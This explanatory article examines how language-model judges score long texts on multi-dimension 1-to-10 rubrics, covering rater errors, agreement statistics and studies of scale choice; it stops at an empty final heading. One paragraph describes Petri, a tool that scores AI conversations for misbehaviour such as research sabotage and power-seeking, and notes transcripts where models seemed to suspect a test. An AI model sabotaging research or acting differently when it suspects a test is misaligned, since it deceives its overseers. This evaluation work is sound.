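# Scoring long generated text on several 1-to-10 scales with language-model judges, and what a one-sentence rationale does to the scores

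## Rating text on several 1-to-10 scales: terms and statistics

People who build systems that write stories, research reports or long mathematical derivations need a way to tell whether the results are good, and human readers are slow and expensive. A common substitute is a judge, a language model that scores a text using written instructions called a rubric. The rubric lists the qualities to score, called dimensions, such as coherence or relevance, and usually describes what some or all of the scores mean. Often the judge must also write a rationale, a reason of one or two sentences for its scores.

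Suppose a language-model judge gives a report 8 for coherence and 6 for depth, and a developer averages such scores over a few hundred reports to conclude that one system writes better than another. That conclusion is safe only if an 8 reliably means more of the quality than a 7 does, and psychologists have known for about a century that human raters often don't score this consistently.

### The format and where it is in use

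A complete prompt can be quite short. This one is an illustration of the type:

> You will read a research report and the question it was meant to answer. Rate the report on four qualities, using whole numbers from 1 to 10.
>
> Relevance: how fully the report answers the question.
> Coherence: how well each part follows from the one before.
> Depth: how far the report goes beyond the obvious.
> Clarity: how easily an educated reader can follow it.
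>
> For each quality, 1 means a complete failure, 4 means serious faults, 7 means good work with minor faults, and 10 means that an expert editor would change nothing.
>
> First write one sentence giving the main reason for your scores. Then give the scores. Answer only in this form:
> {"reason": "...", "relevance": 0, "coherence": 0, "depth": 0, "clarity": 0}
>
> Question: [question]
> Report: [report]

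Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a very similar format in *CALM*. CALM is a method for reducing wasted words in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To check that the shortened reasoning still held together as a derivation, the team had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, judge a much smaller model's attempts at 60 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. For each problem, the judge scored eight versions of the reasoning, one at full length and seven shortened by different methods. Full-length reasoning on MATH-500 averages about 3,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these texts are long, though they are mathematical working rather than ordinary prose.

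The judge was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer. It wrote a one-sentence rationale and then scored completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, which is equivalent to a 1-to-10 scale multiplied by ten. The rubric describes only four of the ten levels. On completeness, 100 means that all the essential links are present, 70 that the main route is there with thin support in places, 40 that a major part is missing, and 10 that the answer has no derivation. The judge had to interpolate for the levels in between, such as 50 or 80. The prompt also instructed it not to solve the problem itself, and not to lower the conciseness score merely because steps were missing.

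Safety testing also uses this format. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, stages a scenario for another, the target, and a judge scores the resulting conversation for misbehaviour. *Inspect Petri*, from the nonprofit Meridian Labs, which now develops the tool, lists 38 built-in dimensions, each with a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic, where Petri began, has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research. Petri's level descriptions can be even sparser than CALM's. The sample rubric for power-seeking in *Scorer*, an older page of Petri's documentation, describes only scores of 1 and 10.

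By default, Petri's judge scores all its dimensions in a single call. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared this with a judge that scores one dimension per call. They hand-labelled 65 transcripts that had already been flagged because the target seemed to suspect a test, and the one-at-a-time judge came closer to the human labels. They adopted it for two of their three judge scores. They kept the joint judge for the third, a general "concerning" score, because that score is meant to sum up the specific kinds of misbehaviour scored in the same call. The comparison was small and used a narrow selection of transcripts.

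WritingBench is the best-known example for creative and practical writing. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reproduces its scoring prompt, which uses five criteria that a model generates for each writing request, with a level description for each pair of scores from 1–2 to 9–10. The judge returns an integer and then a reason, and according to *Writer-R1* (2026) it scores one criterion at a time. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has a judge score long research reports from 0 to 10 with a concise justification. Each call covers several criteria within one dimension. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) has six qualities of a story scored in one call, on a scale with a maximum of 5, with one sentence of textual evidence for each.

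### How a model arrives at a number

CALM's judge gives its reason before the scores and WritingBench's judge gives it after. The difference matters because of how language models write, which is one token at a time. At each position the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u))

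where ℓ(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network then computes a new set of logits for the next position. The method that Liu and colleagues were testing intervenes at exactly this point. In its softer version it takes up to 10 off the logits of words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which at the limit cuts their weight relative to other tokens by a factor of about 22,000.

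Suppose a judge has reached the place where the coherence score belongs, and the logits of "7", "8" and "9" are 2, 3 and 1, with everything else negligible. The probabilities come to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. This is the judge's score distribution for that text. What the user sees depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, which Liu and colleagues used, the software always takes the likeliest token and the score is 8. At temperature 1 it draws from the distribution, and about one run in four gives a 7. A researcher with access to the probabilities can also compute their mean, 7.8, which keeps some information that the single number throws away. (Some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0", so that the top and bottom of the scale begin alike, and computing the mean then takes more care.)

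A score can depend only on the text that precedes it. In a reason-first format, that text includes the rationale, and a different sentence could change every probability in the example. In a score-first format, the content of the rationale cannot have affected the score. The judge writes the rationale after the score, and it may be no more than a plausible defence of it. The request for a rationale could still change the score in this format, because the request is in the prompt, which precedes both.

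Many current models complicate this by generating reasoning, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. A score that comes first in the visible output may therefore follow several hundred words of reasoning, so one can infer little from the order of the fields about what the score is based on.

The same logic applies between dimensions, because a judge that gives four scores in one answer produces the fourth with the first three already in its context. Language models have shown anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later one, in other settings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with invented management decisions. In the control version, the model chose what share of a budget to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, it first had to say whether it would allocate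 more than some arbitrary figure, such as 87%. The study ran tests of this kind for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models. Scoring an essay differs from allocating a budget, and a judge's own earlier score isn't arbitrary, so the result only makes anchoring between dimensions reasonable to look for.

### The classical rater errors

Edward Thorndike's "A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings" (1920) drew on data that included army officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated too strongly and too evenly to be separate observations. Thorndike concluded that a rater forms a general impression of a person and lets it influence the rating of each quality, and he named this the halo. In "Rating the Ratings" (1980), Frank Saal, Ronald Downey and Mary Anne Lahey reviewed the literature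 on halo, leniency and severity, central tendency, and restriction of range. They found that researchers often used one name for different things and measured the same thing with different statistics.

Severity is a rater's general tendency to score lower than a reference, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applies the term in this sense to language models and estimates severity with many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical model that separates the rater's harshness from the quality of the text. If one judge with one rubric scores everything two points too low, the differences between runs stay the same. In *Interpreting Results*, part of Petri's documentation, Meridian Labs advises users to look at these differences rather than the absolute 1-to-10 scores. A constant offset can, however, change which texts pass a fixed cut-off,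 such as "publish if the score is at least 7".

Restriction of range, or compression, means that a rater's scores spread too little, wherever on the scale they fall. It is called central tendency when the scores cluster around the middle, and a ceiling effect when they cluster near the top, which makes good texts hard to tell from very good ones. Subtracting one run's scores from another's does not correct any of these problems, because compression also shrinks the differences between runs.

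Prompt writers seem to expect judges to use only part of the scale. *NanoResearch* (2026) instructs its judge to be strict and use the full scale when scoring whole drafts of scientific papers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instructs its judge twice to use the full range, forbids giving everyone high scores, and adds that a score from 8.0 to 8.9 means good work, "not average". Scores in a narrow range can still be correct. Sixty competent reports may all deserve scores between 6 and 8, and only comparison with a reference from outside the judge can show whether they do.

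The same difficulty is sharper for halo, because a text that lacks coherence will often lack clarity too. Some correlation between dimensions is therefore genuine, and halo is only the correlation beyond that. The scores from CALM show how hard the two are to separate. Across the eight versions of the reasoning, the average scores for completeness and justification correlate above 0.99. Full-length reasoning averaged 91.0 and 89.8, and the most drastic shortening averaged 28.0 and 19.8. The judge may have based both scores on a single impression. But cutting a derivation short removes both steps and support for the answer, so a careful mathematician might have produced the same pattern. Conciseness moved in the opposite direction, from 60.5 for the full-length reasoning to 79.5 for the most drastic shortening, so the judge was not simply repeating an overall verdict on all four dimensions.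 Human scores for the same derivations on the same four dimensions would be needed to show how strongly the qualities go together for careful readers.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which scores repeat when the same judge or another rater scores a text again. Validity is the extent to which scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure. A judge that gives every text a 7 is perfectly consistent, but its scores don't measure quality. Setting the temperature to 0 or averaging ten runs makes a judge's scores more consistent with each other, but Sunkavalli notes that replication "sharpens a biased number" without removing the bias.

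The usual evidence for validity is agreement with expert human ratings, but those ratings are not perfectly reliable either. In classical test theory, the expected observed correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between the underlying qualities multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the expert ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect judge, with no noise and exactly the right idea of quality, will correlate with them at only about 0.80. A correlation of 0.5 between a judge and one hurried human reader may therefore be weaker evidence against the judge than it seems. The judge may still be badly wrong in other respects, such as severity, which a correlation does not measure.

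### Measuring agreement

Five texts are enough to show how the common statistics differ. Suppose people score them 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a judge scores the same texts 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8.

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, whatever the line's height and slope. Here it is 0.94, which most researchers would consider high. But the line's slope is 0.25, so when the human score rises by four points, the judge's score rises by only one on average. The judge's scores also differ from the human scores by an average of 2 points per text, ignoring sign. The average signed error is +1.2, which suggests mild leniency, but the judge scores the worst text 4 points too high and the best text 2 points too low.

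Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of texts that the two raters rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Here the raters agree on eight of the ten pairs and conflict on none. The other two pairs are ties, because the judge gave two texts a 7 and two an 8. Tau is therefore 0.80, or 0.89 using tau-b, which adjusts for ties. An offset doesn't change tau, and a narrow spread changes it only when rounding to whole numbers gives different texts the same score.

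Quadratically weighted kappa, a standard measure in essay scoring, works from the actual distances. Square the difference between the two scores for each text and take the mean; here that is 6. Then do the same for every possible pairing of a human score with a judge score, as if somebody had shuffled the texts; here that gives 10. Kappa is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. Because the differences enter as squares, one error of four points costs as much as sixteen errors of one point. An equivalent formula shows where the agreement went:

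kappa = 2 × covariance / (human variance + judge variance + squared difference of the means)

which in this case is 2 × 2 / (8 + 0.56 + 1.44). Take away the offset, the 1.44, and kappa rises only to 0.47. Most of the fall from 0.94 comes from the judge's narrow spread.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates what share of the variation in scores is due to real differences between the texts. Its absolute-agreement form counts a constant offset between raters as disagreement and gives 0.45 for the five texts. The consistency form ignores that offset and gives 0.47. Papers do not always specify which form they used, and the two can differ greatly when a judge is consistently harsh.

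Two simpler judges help separate the effects. One scores every text exactly one point lower than people do. The other matches people's average score, but its scores are half as spread out as theirs.

| | One point low (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | Half the spread (4, 5, 6, 7, 8) | Worked example (6, 7, 7, 8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
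| Slope of judge on human scores | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mean signed error | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Both of the simpler judges have Pearson and Kendall correlations of 1. Their kappa and ICC values are lower, but a reader who sees only a value of 0.80 can't tell whether severity or compression lowered it. The reader also needs the mean signed error and the slope, or a plot of the scores, and many papers report none of these.

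All the correlations also depend on which texts are scored. In the worked example, Pearson's correlation drops from 0.94 to 0.87 if we keep only the three texts that people scored 6, 8 and 10, even though the judge's scores are unchanged. Developers who compare several strong systems usually have a similarly narrow range of quality, with very few bad texts.

A simple straight-line correction fitted to the human scores removes some of the judge's error. It turns the judge's 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 into about 1.7, 5.3, 5.3, 8.9, 8.9, and the average error falls from 2 points to 0.9. The correction was fitted to these same five texts, so it would do worse on new ones. No such correction can separate the texts that people scored 4 and 6, because the judge gave both a 7. The judge may still have assigned different probabilities to the possible scores for those two texts, which is why some researchers prefer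 the mean of the score distribution to the single number the judge prints.

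## GPT-4 scoring news summaries on four qualities from 1 to 10

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for several of these rater errors in one dataset. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models of 2023, score short news summaries. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the same tests would work on any judge.

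The summaries come from SummEval, a public dataset built on 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article has 16 summaries by different systems, and experts rated all 1,600 of them on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences work together, consistency is whether the facts match the article, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary includes the right content.

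The prompt gave the model the role of a writing editor's automatic evaluator and told it to match expert ratings closely. In most experiments, the prompt named one quality to score, defined it, and listed some points to consider. It described only the ends of the scale, 1 as very poor and 10 as very good, and asked for a whole-number score "first, then a rationale".

The prompt nominally uses a score-first format with a rationale, but the rationale hardly mattered. The form at the bottom of the same prompt specified "Scores ONLY", and Stureborg and colleagues say that it is generally safe to cut the answer off after 10 to 20 tokens, since the number has appeared by then. In effect, they studied bare scores for texts of a few sentences, which is quite different from scoring a report of several thousand words and justifying the score.

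### Unused scores and favourite numbers

In one experiment with a 1-to-100 scale, the two models gave 64,000 scores, mostly between 70 and 100 and almost never below 60. They gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores such as 92, with smaller peaks at other round numbers. The 1-to-10 scale also had gaps. In one run, GPT-4 never gave a 5 for consistency.

The clustering of scores near the top of the scale may be partly justified, since experts also gave most of the summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency. The gaps between the most common scores are harder to justify, because no plausible set of summaries has many that deserve 90, many that deserve 95 and almost none that deserve 92. In practice, a judge that scores this way uses far fewer than a hundred distinct scores.

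Which scores a model favours depends on the task. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades again bunched on multiples of 5, but the most common was 65. Some of the preference exists even when there is nothing to grade. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) had five open models produce random numbers within a scoring range. Llama favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce 1. These preferences changed when the prompt also described the grading task, so a developer can't measure them once and apply the same correction to every prompt.

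Newer models still tend to give round numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models from the GPT-5.4 family allocated investment portfolios, and 89% to 97% of the percentages they chose were multiples of 5, where an even spread would give 20%. With web search, the share fell to between 63% and 69%. Allocating a portfolio is a different task from grading, and human investors also round.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on many numerical ranges, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. With a range of 6 to 7, 16% of the scores differed from those on the reference scale by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% for a range of 6.2 to 7.2. The judge probably stops at a round number just below the maximum. A 7.0 on the second range becomes 80 after rescaling, even if the judge would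 have given full marks on an ordinary scale. The results for 1.3 to 2.04 fit this explanation, since 2.0 becomes 95 on that range and only 12% of the scores differed by more than 10 points. Nobody would choose such ranges in practice, but they make the judge's preference for round numbers easy to see.

### Five, ten or a hundred points

A judge with only five scores to choose from will give many summaries the same one. Stureborg and colleagues therefore tried several ways of giving GPT-4 more scores, and compared each with the experts' scores using Kendall's tau. Two of these let GPT-4 adjust a 1-to-5 score by a third of a point, one in words ("weak 4", "strong 4") and the other in decimals (3.67, 4.33). Another averaged ten answers sampled at temperature 1, which approximates the mean of the score distribution.

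| Scale | Possible scores in one answer | Average tau, one answer at temperature 0 | Average tau, mean of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, adjusted in words | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, adjusted in decimals | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.428 means that the judge puts about 71 out of 100 pairs of summaries in the same order as the experts, and 29 in the opposite order. A tau of 0.339 means about 67 pairs are in the same order. The 1-to-10 scale did best, but the range from worst to best is narrow. Some of its gain over the 1-to-5 scale may come from having fewer ties, depending on how the calculation treats them.

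The 1-to-10 scale also did best on only one dimension, relevance. The 1-to-100 scale was slightly better for coherence (0.463 against 0.450) and much worse for relevance (0.339 against 0.462), and the decimal version was best for consistency and fluency. Stureborg and colleagues had no explanation for these differences and took them as a warning that settings tuned on one dimension may not suit another. Although the two adjusted scales have the same 13 levels, writing the adjustment as a decimal instead of a word raised tau from 0.369 to 0.413, about half the gain from moving from five points to ten. Differences of this size on a single dataset are weak support for preferring ten points, and *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranks the scales the other way.

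Even the best of these correlations is too low to justify trusting individual scores. When Stureborg and colleagues plotted the judge's scores against the experts', summaries that the judge scored the same had a wide range of expert ratings. Averages over hundreds of summaries can still show which of two systems writes better summaries, as long as the errors don't favour one of them.

### Four scores in one answer

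To test for anchoring, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four dimensions in one answer, always in the order coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance. They split the answers by whether the coherence score was above or below 5 and compared the consistency scores in the two groups. If GPT-4 scored the two qualities separately, the consistency scores should differ between the groups only as much as the summaries' actual consistency does. That difference should be modest, because a well-organised summary can still get the facts wrong.

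The correlation between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. Squaring these figures gives the share of variance the two scores have in common, which is 96% for GPT-4 and 10% for people. In this format, GPT-4's consistency score therefore added almost no information to the coherence score that came before it. The experts' consistency scores fell in a narrow range, which probably lowers the human correlation a little but can hardly explain a gap this large.

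The correlation doesn't prove that the first score caused the second, though, because a halo, or shared impression of the summary, could produce it without any anchoring. Changing the order of the questions helps to separate the two, because only the scores already in the context change. Stureborg and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, moving coherence from first place to second, third and fourth. The tau between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. Earlier scores do seem to have made the coherence score a little worse, but only by putting about two more pairs in 100 in the wrong order, and the effect doesn't grow steadily. Anchoring of that size would not produce a correlation of 0.979, so a halo probably explains most of it, unless GPT-4 was much more prone to anchoring than GPT-3.5.

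A more direct test is to insert an earlier score that has nothing to do with the text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this with a judge that scores from 0 to 5. The prompt says that the answer is a revision and gives a previous judge's score, which is actually a random number below 4. A separate condition mentions the revision but gives no score, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of knowing that the answer was revised. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the judge's independence. However, its anchor is presented as another judge's overall score, which a judge may reasonably treat as evidence, whereas the anchor in SummEval was the judge's own score for a different quality.

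### Repeat agreement and the proposed remedies

Stureborg and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the same summaries several times and measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4's repeated scores had an alpha of 0.587, lower than the 0.659 among the human experts, although one would normally expect a single rater to agree with itself better than several raters agree with each other.

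People agreed with one another on fluency much more than GPT-4 agreed with itself across runs (0.726 against 0.484), but GPT-4 was more consistent on relevance (0.589 against 0.453), where the experts often disagreed about what mattered in an article. GPT-4's scores for one dimension at a time agreed with its scores for all four together at only 0.513. Its 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scores agreed at 0.597 once the ten levels were grouped into five, so switching between those scales changed the scores no more than running the judge again.

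Newer work has overturned this finding. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared people and models on a matched design and found language-model judges more self-consistent than human experts and far more so than crowd workers. It also found that judges from different model families disagree 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after removing differences in how they use the scale. The scores from a panel of five related models are therefore less independent than they appear.

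Based on these results, Stureborg and colleagues recommended using a 1-to-10 scale, leaving out step-by-step reasoning and setting the temperature to 0, including the source article even for qualities that don't depend on it, and scoring only one quality per answer. They tested this combination with GPT-4-Turbo on RoSE, a second dataset, in which the human score is the share of an article's key facts that a summary covers. Their judge did significantly better than G-Eval, an earlier GPT-4 method, on both news articles and chat dialogues. Compared with a prompt by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee, which asks for a rating and then an explanation, it did significantly better only on the news articles. Its tau was only 0.220 on the news articles and 0.308 on the dialogues.

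This test can't show which recommendations helped. It didn't test the separate-answers rule, because RoSE has only one quality to score. Others have adopted the rule anyway. For instance, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call as its main method and cites Stureborg and colleagues among its reasons.

### How many judgements a set of scores contains

If two scores correlate at 0.979, the four scores may reflect little more than one judgement. Another result from SummEval also suggests this. When Stureborg and colleagues removed the article from GPT-3.5's prompt, the tau for relevance fell from 0.330 to 0.183. Nobody can tell from a summary alone whether it picked the right content, so the remaining agreement must come from general features of the writing that tend to go with relevance.

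GPT-4 also tended to give higher coherence scores to summaries with lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Summaries it rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it rated 2. For summaries given the same ratings by experts, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80. GPT-4's scores tracked predictability more closely than the experts' did on coherence and relevance, and about as closely on fluency. A bias toward predictable text would push all four scores up or down together, even if the rubric included instructions to score them separately.

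Factor analysis can estimate how many distinct judgements lie behind the scores. It looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among the scores. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) applied it to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compared each answer with a reference model's answer on five criteria. For each criterion, it wrote a brief justification and then gave one of five verdicts, from much worse to much better. This format is further from the one in question than SummEval's is. The prompt included an explicit instruction not to mix the criteria.

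Three factors accounted for 64% of the variance in the five scores. Feuer and colleagues named them quality, accuracy and brevity. The table gives the loadings, which are the correlations between each criterion and each factor.

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
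| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Share of all variance | 41% | 12% | 11% |

GPT-4o's five scores contain perhaps three distinct judgements, because completeness, correctness and style are largely the same judgement. The factor loadings imply a correlation of about 0.8 between correctness and style, which a careful reader would want to judge separately. Correctness is partly independent, as the accuracy factor shows, and conciseness is mostly independent of the other scores. Safety is unrelated to the other four. It may be a separate judgement, or its scores may hardly vary because few requests of this kind raise a safety question.

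As with CALM's scores, some of this overlap could be real, and there are no human scores to show how much. (For student essays, Sunkavalli estimates halo from the residuals, the part of each score left over after the model accounts for essay quality.) Feuer and colleagues provide a better clue with a test in which they deliberately changed the answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the overall score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The sarcasm is a more drastic change because it runs through the whole text, but a judge that weighed correctness separately should have reacted more strongly to the errors.

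A judge often gives an overall verdict as well, and one can ask whether that verdict follows from the dimension scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. They model the overall verdict o as a weighted sum of the dimension scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

A second version of the formula adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. The measure is the higher of the two R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in the verdict that the formula explains. An R² of 1 means the formula gives the verdict exactly from the five scores.

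The value was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.55 for GPT-3.5. Two open models did worse: QwQ-32B reached 0.48 when it reasoned first and about 0.40 when it didn't, and DeepSeek-R1-32B reached 0.29 with reasoning and between 0.10 and 0.13 without. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats the unexplained part as bias from outside the rubric and uses √(1 − R²) to decide how much random noise to add to a judge's scores.

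That reading is too harsh in one respect, because the 2025 prompt told the judge to think about how much each criterion should count for each task, so that facts might matter most in one answer and style in another. A judge that did this would use different weights for different requests, and a formula with a single set of weights would count those differences as unexplained variation. Another problem with the DeepSeek figures is that the software failed to extract 13% to 17% of that judge's verdicts in the two main settings and entered a tie instead, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. Still, a verdict that shares only a tenth of its variation with the scores printed above it is a poor summary of them. A developer who wants an overall score can avoid the problem by computing it from the dimension scores with fixed weights.

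Scoring each dimension in a separate call might make the dimensions more distinct. When the 2025 study tried this for correctness, conciseness and style, the scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The cheaper joint format may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know which model is best. The stable ranking is only weak evidence about whether the separate scores overlapped less.

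### Judges since GPT-4

Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.4, and found that the larger and more capable ones were generally better at telling good answers from bad and less affected by the choice of numerical range. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of a text from the judge's inconsistency. It found consistently high reliability on all four SummEval dimensions. On other datasets the results depended on the criterion, and reliability was weak for coherence in a collection of chatbot answers.

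Small models that run on a single machine now agree with the SummEval experts roughly as well as GPT-4 did in 2024. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of these models, Microsoft's Phi-4, had a Spearman correlation with the experts of 0.62 for coherence, 0.56 for consistency, 0.48 for relevance and 0.42 for fluency. These figures are not clearly better than GPT-4's, which are Kendall's tau, because Spearman's coefficient is usually higher than tau on the same data. Fluency was also the hardest dimension for GPT-4.

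Leniency still depends heavily on the set-up. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers were accurate. The design of the judge rarely changed its overall accuracy, but a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model lowered it by up to 56.1 points. Judging is also harder than it used to be, because the systems developers compare are closer in quality. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* compared only ten current frontier models, differences between them accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of its four question sets.

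Newer judges' scores can still cluster near the top of a 1-to-10 scale. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,000 summaries by a small model on faithfulness, coverage, coherence and conciseness. GPT-5.2's average for faithfulness, the equivalent of SummEval's consistency, was 9.64. If it gave only whole numbers, at least 64% of the summaries got a 10. Claude's average was 7.82. GPT-5.2 found no invented content in the summaries, while Claude found some in 25.5% of them. Five people then checked 100 cases in which the judges disagreed, and sided with Claude in 84% of them and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. GPT-5.2 gave high faithfulness scores even to summaries with small factual errors.

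## The same texts scored out of 5, 10 and 100

Of the scales Stureborg and colleagues tried with GPT-4, 1 to 10 gave the best agreement with experts' ranking of news summaries. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* used some of the same summaries but found that models agreed with people least on a scale of 0 to 10 and most on a scale of 0 to 5. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and neither is strong enough to settle which scale a developer should use.

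In the newer study, twelve graduate students and six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B) scored the same 150 items out of 5, out of 10 and out of 100. The students scored each set of items in sessions about a week or more apart, in a new random order each time. Everyone could use fractions, so a rater who thought a text deserved 3.7 out of 5 didn't have to round it to 4. Allowing fractions separates the scale's range from its number of levels, which most comparisons mix up.

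The models gave only numbers. For the SummEval summaries, they scored the same four qualities as GPT-4 had, plus overall quality, in one answer. For MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with a chatbot, they gave an overall score first and then scored helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. Both prompts are close to the format in question, except that the models gave no rationale and the texts were much shorter. However, the students gave each text a single overall score, so the study can't show how the scale affects the separate dimensions.

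### Agreement with people

The researchers used 25 items from each of six benchmarks. For each item, they averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately. They then computed the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages.

| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
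| MoralChoice | A decision in a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | How toxic a statement is | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | A news summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Whether a short answer is true | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | A two-turn conversation | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0-to-10 scale came last on five of the six benchmarks and first on MT-Bench. The task mattered far more than the scale. On every scale, agreement was much lower for summaries and conversations, the two kinds of text most like a report, than for sentence similarity.

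A developer with a single judge should expect less agreement than the bottom row shows, because averaging six models removes some of their individual errors. GPT-4o, the best of the six, reached 0.816, 0.760 and 0.810 on the three scales, while Mistral-7B, the weakest, reached 0.596, 0.592 and 0.643.

### Why pooled reliability looked high

The study also measured how well the six models agreed with each other. On the 0-to-5 scale, the reliability of their average score was 0.944 over all 150 items, almost as high as the students' 0.957. But it was only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval, where the students reached 0.899 and 0.930. The researchers call this a "reliability illusion".

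It comes from how the ICC works. The reliability of an average over k raters is roughly

V / (V + E/k)

where V is the variance of the real differences between items and E is the variance that one rater's errors add, including any tendency to score high or low. With six models, a value of 0.573 means that E is about 4.5 times V. If the summaries' real differences had 20 times the variance and the models made exactly the same errors, the reliability would be 0.96. Pooling has a similar effect, because it mixes summaries of fairly similar quality with sentence pairs that range from identical to unrelated.

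The same formula puts the reliability of a single rater on SummEval at about 0.18 for a model and 0.53 for a student. The student panel was twice as large as the model panel, but this explains little of the gap in reliability between the panels, since six students would still have reached about 0.87.

On the 0-to-10 scale, the models' average differed from the students' by about 0.8 points on MT-Bench and 1.5 points on ToxiGen, yet agreement was lower on MT-Bench (0.570) than on ToxiGen (0.832). The MT-Bench conversations differed so little in quality that even small errors could hide the differences. A judge's reliability on a mixed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on reports from several competent systems.

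### How much worse 0 to 10 really is

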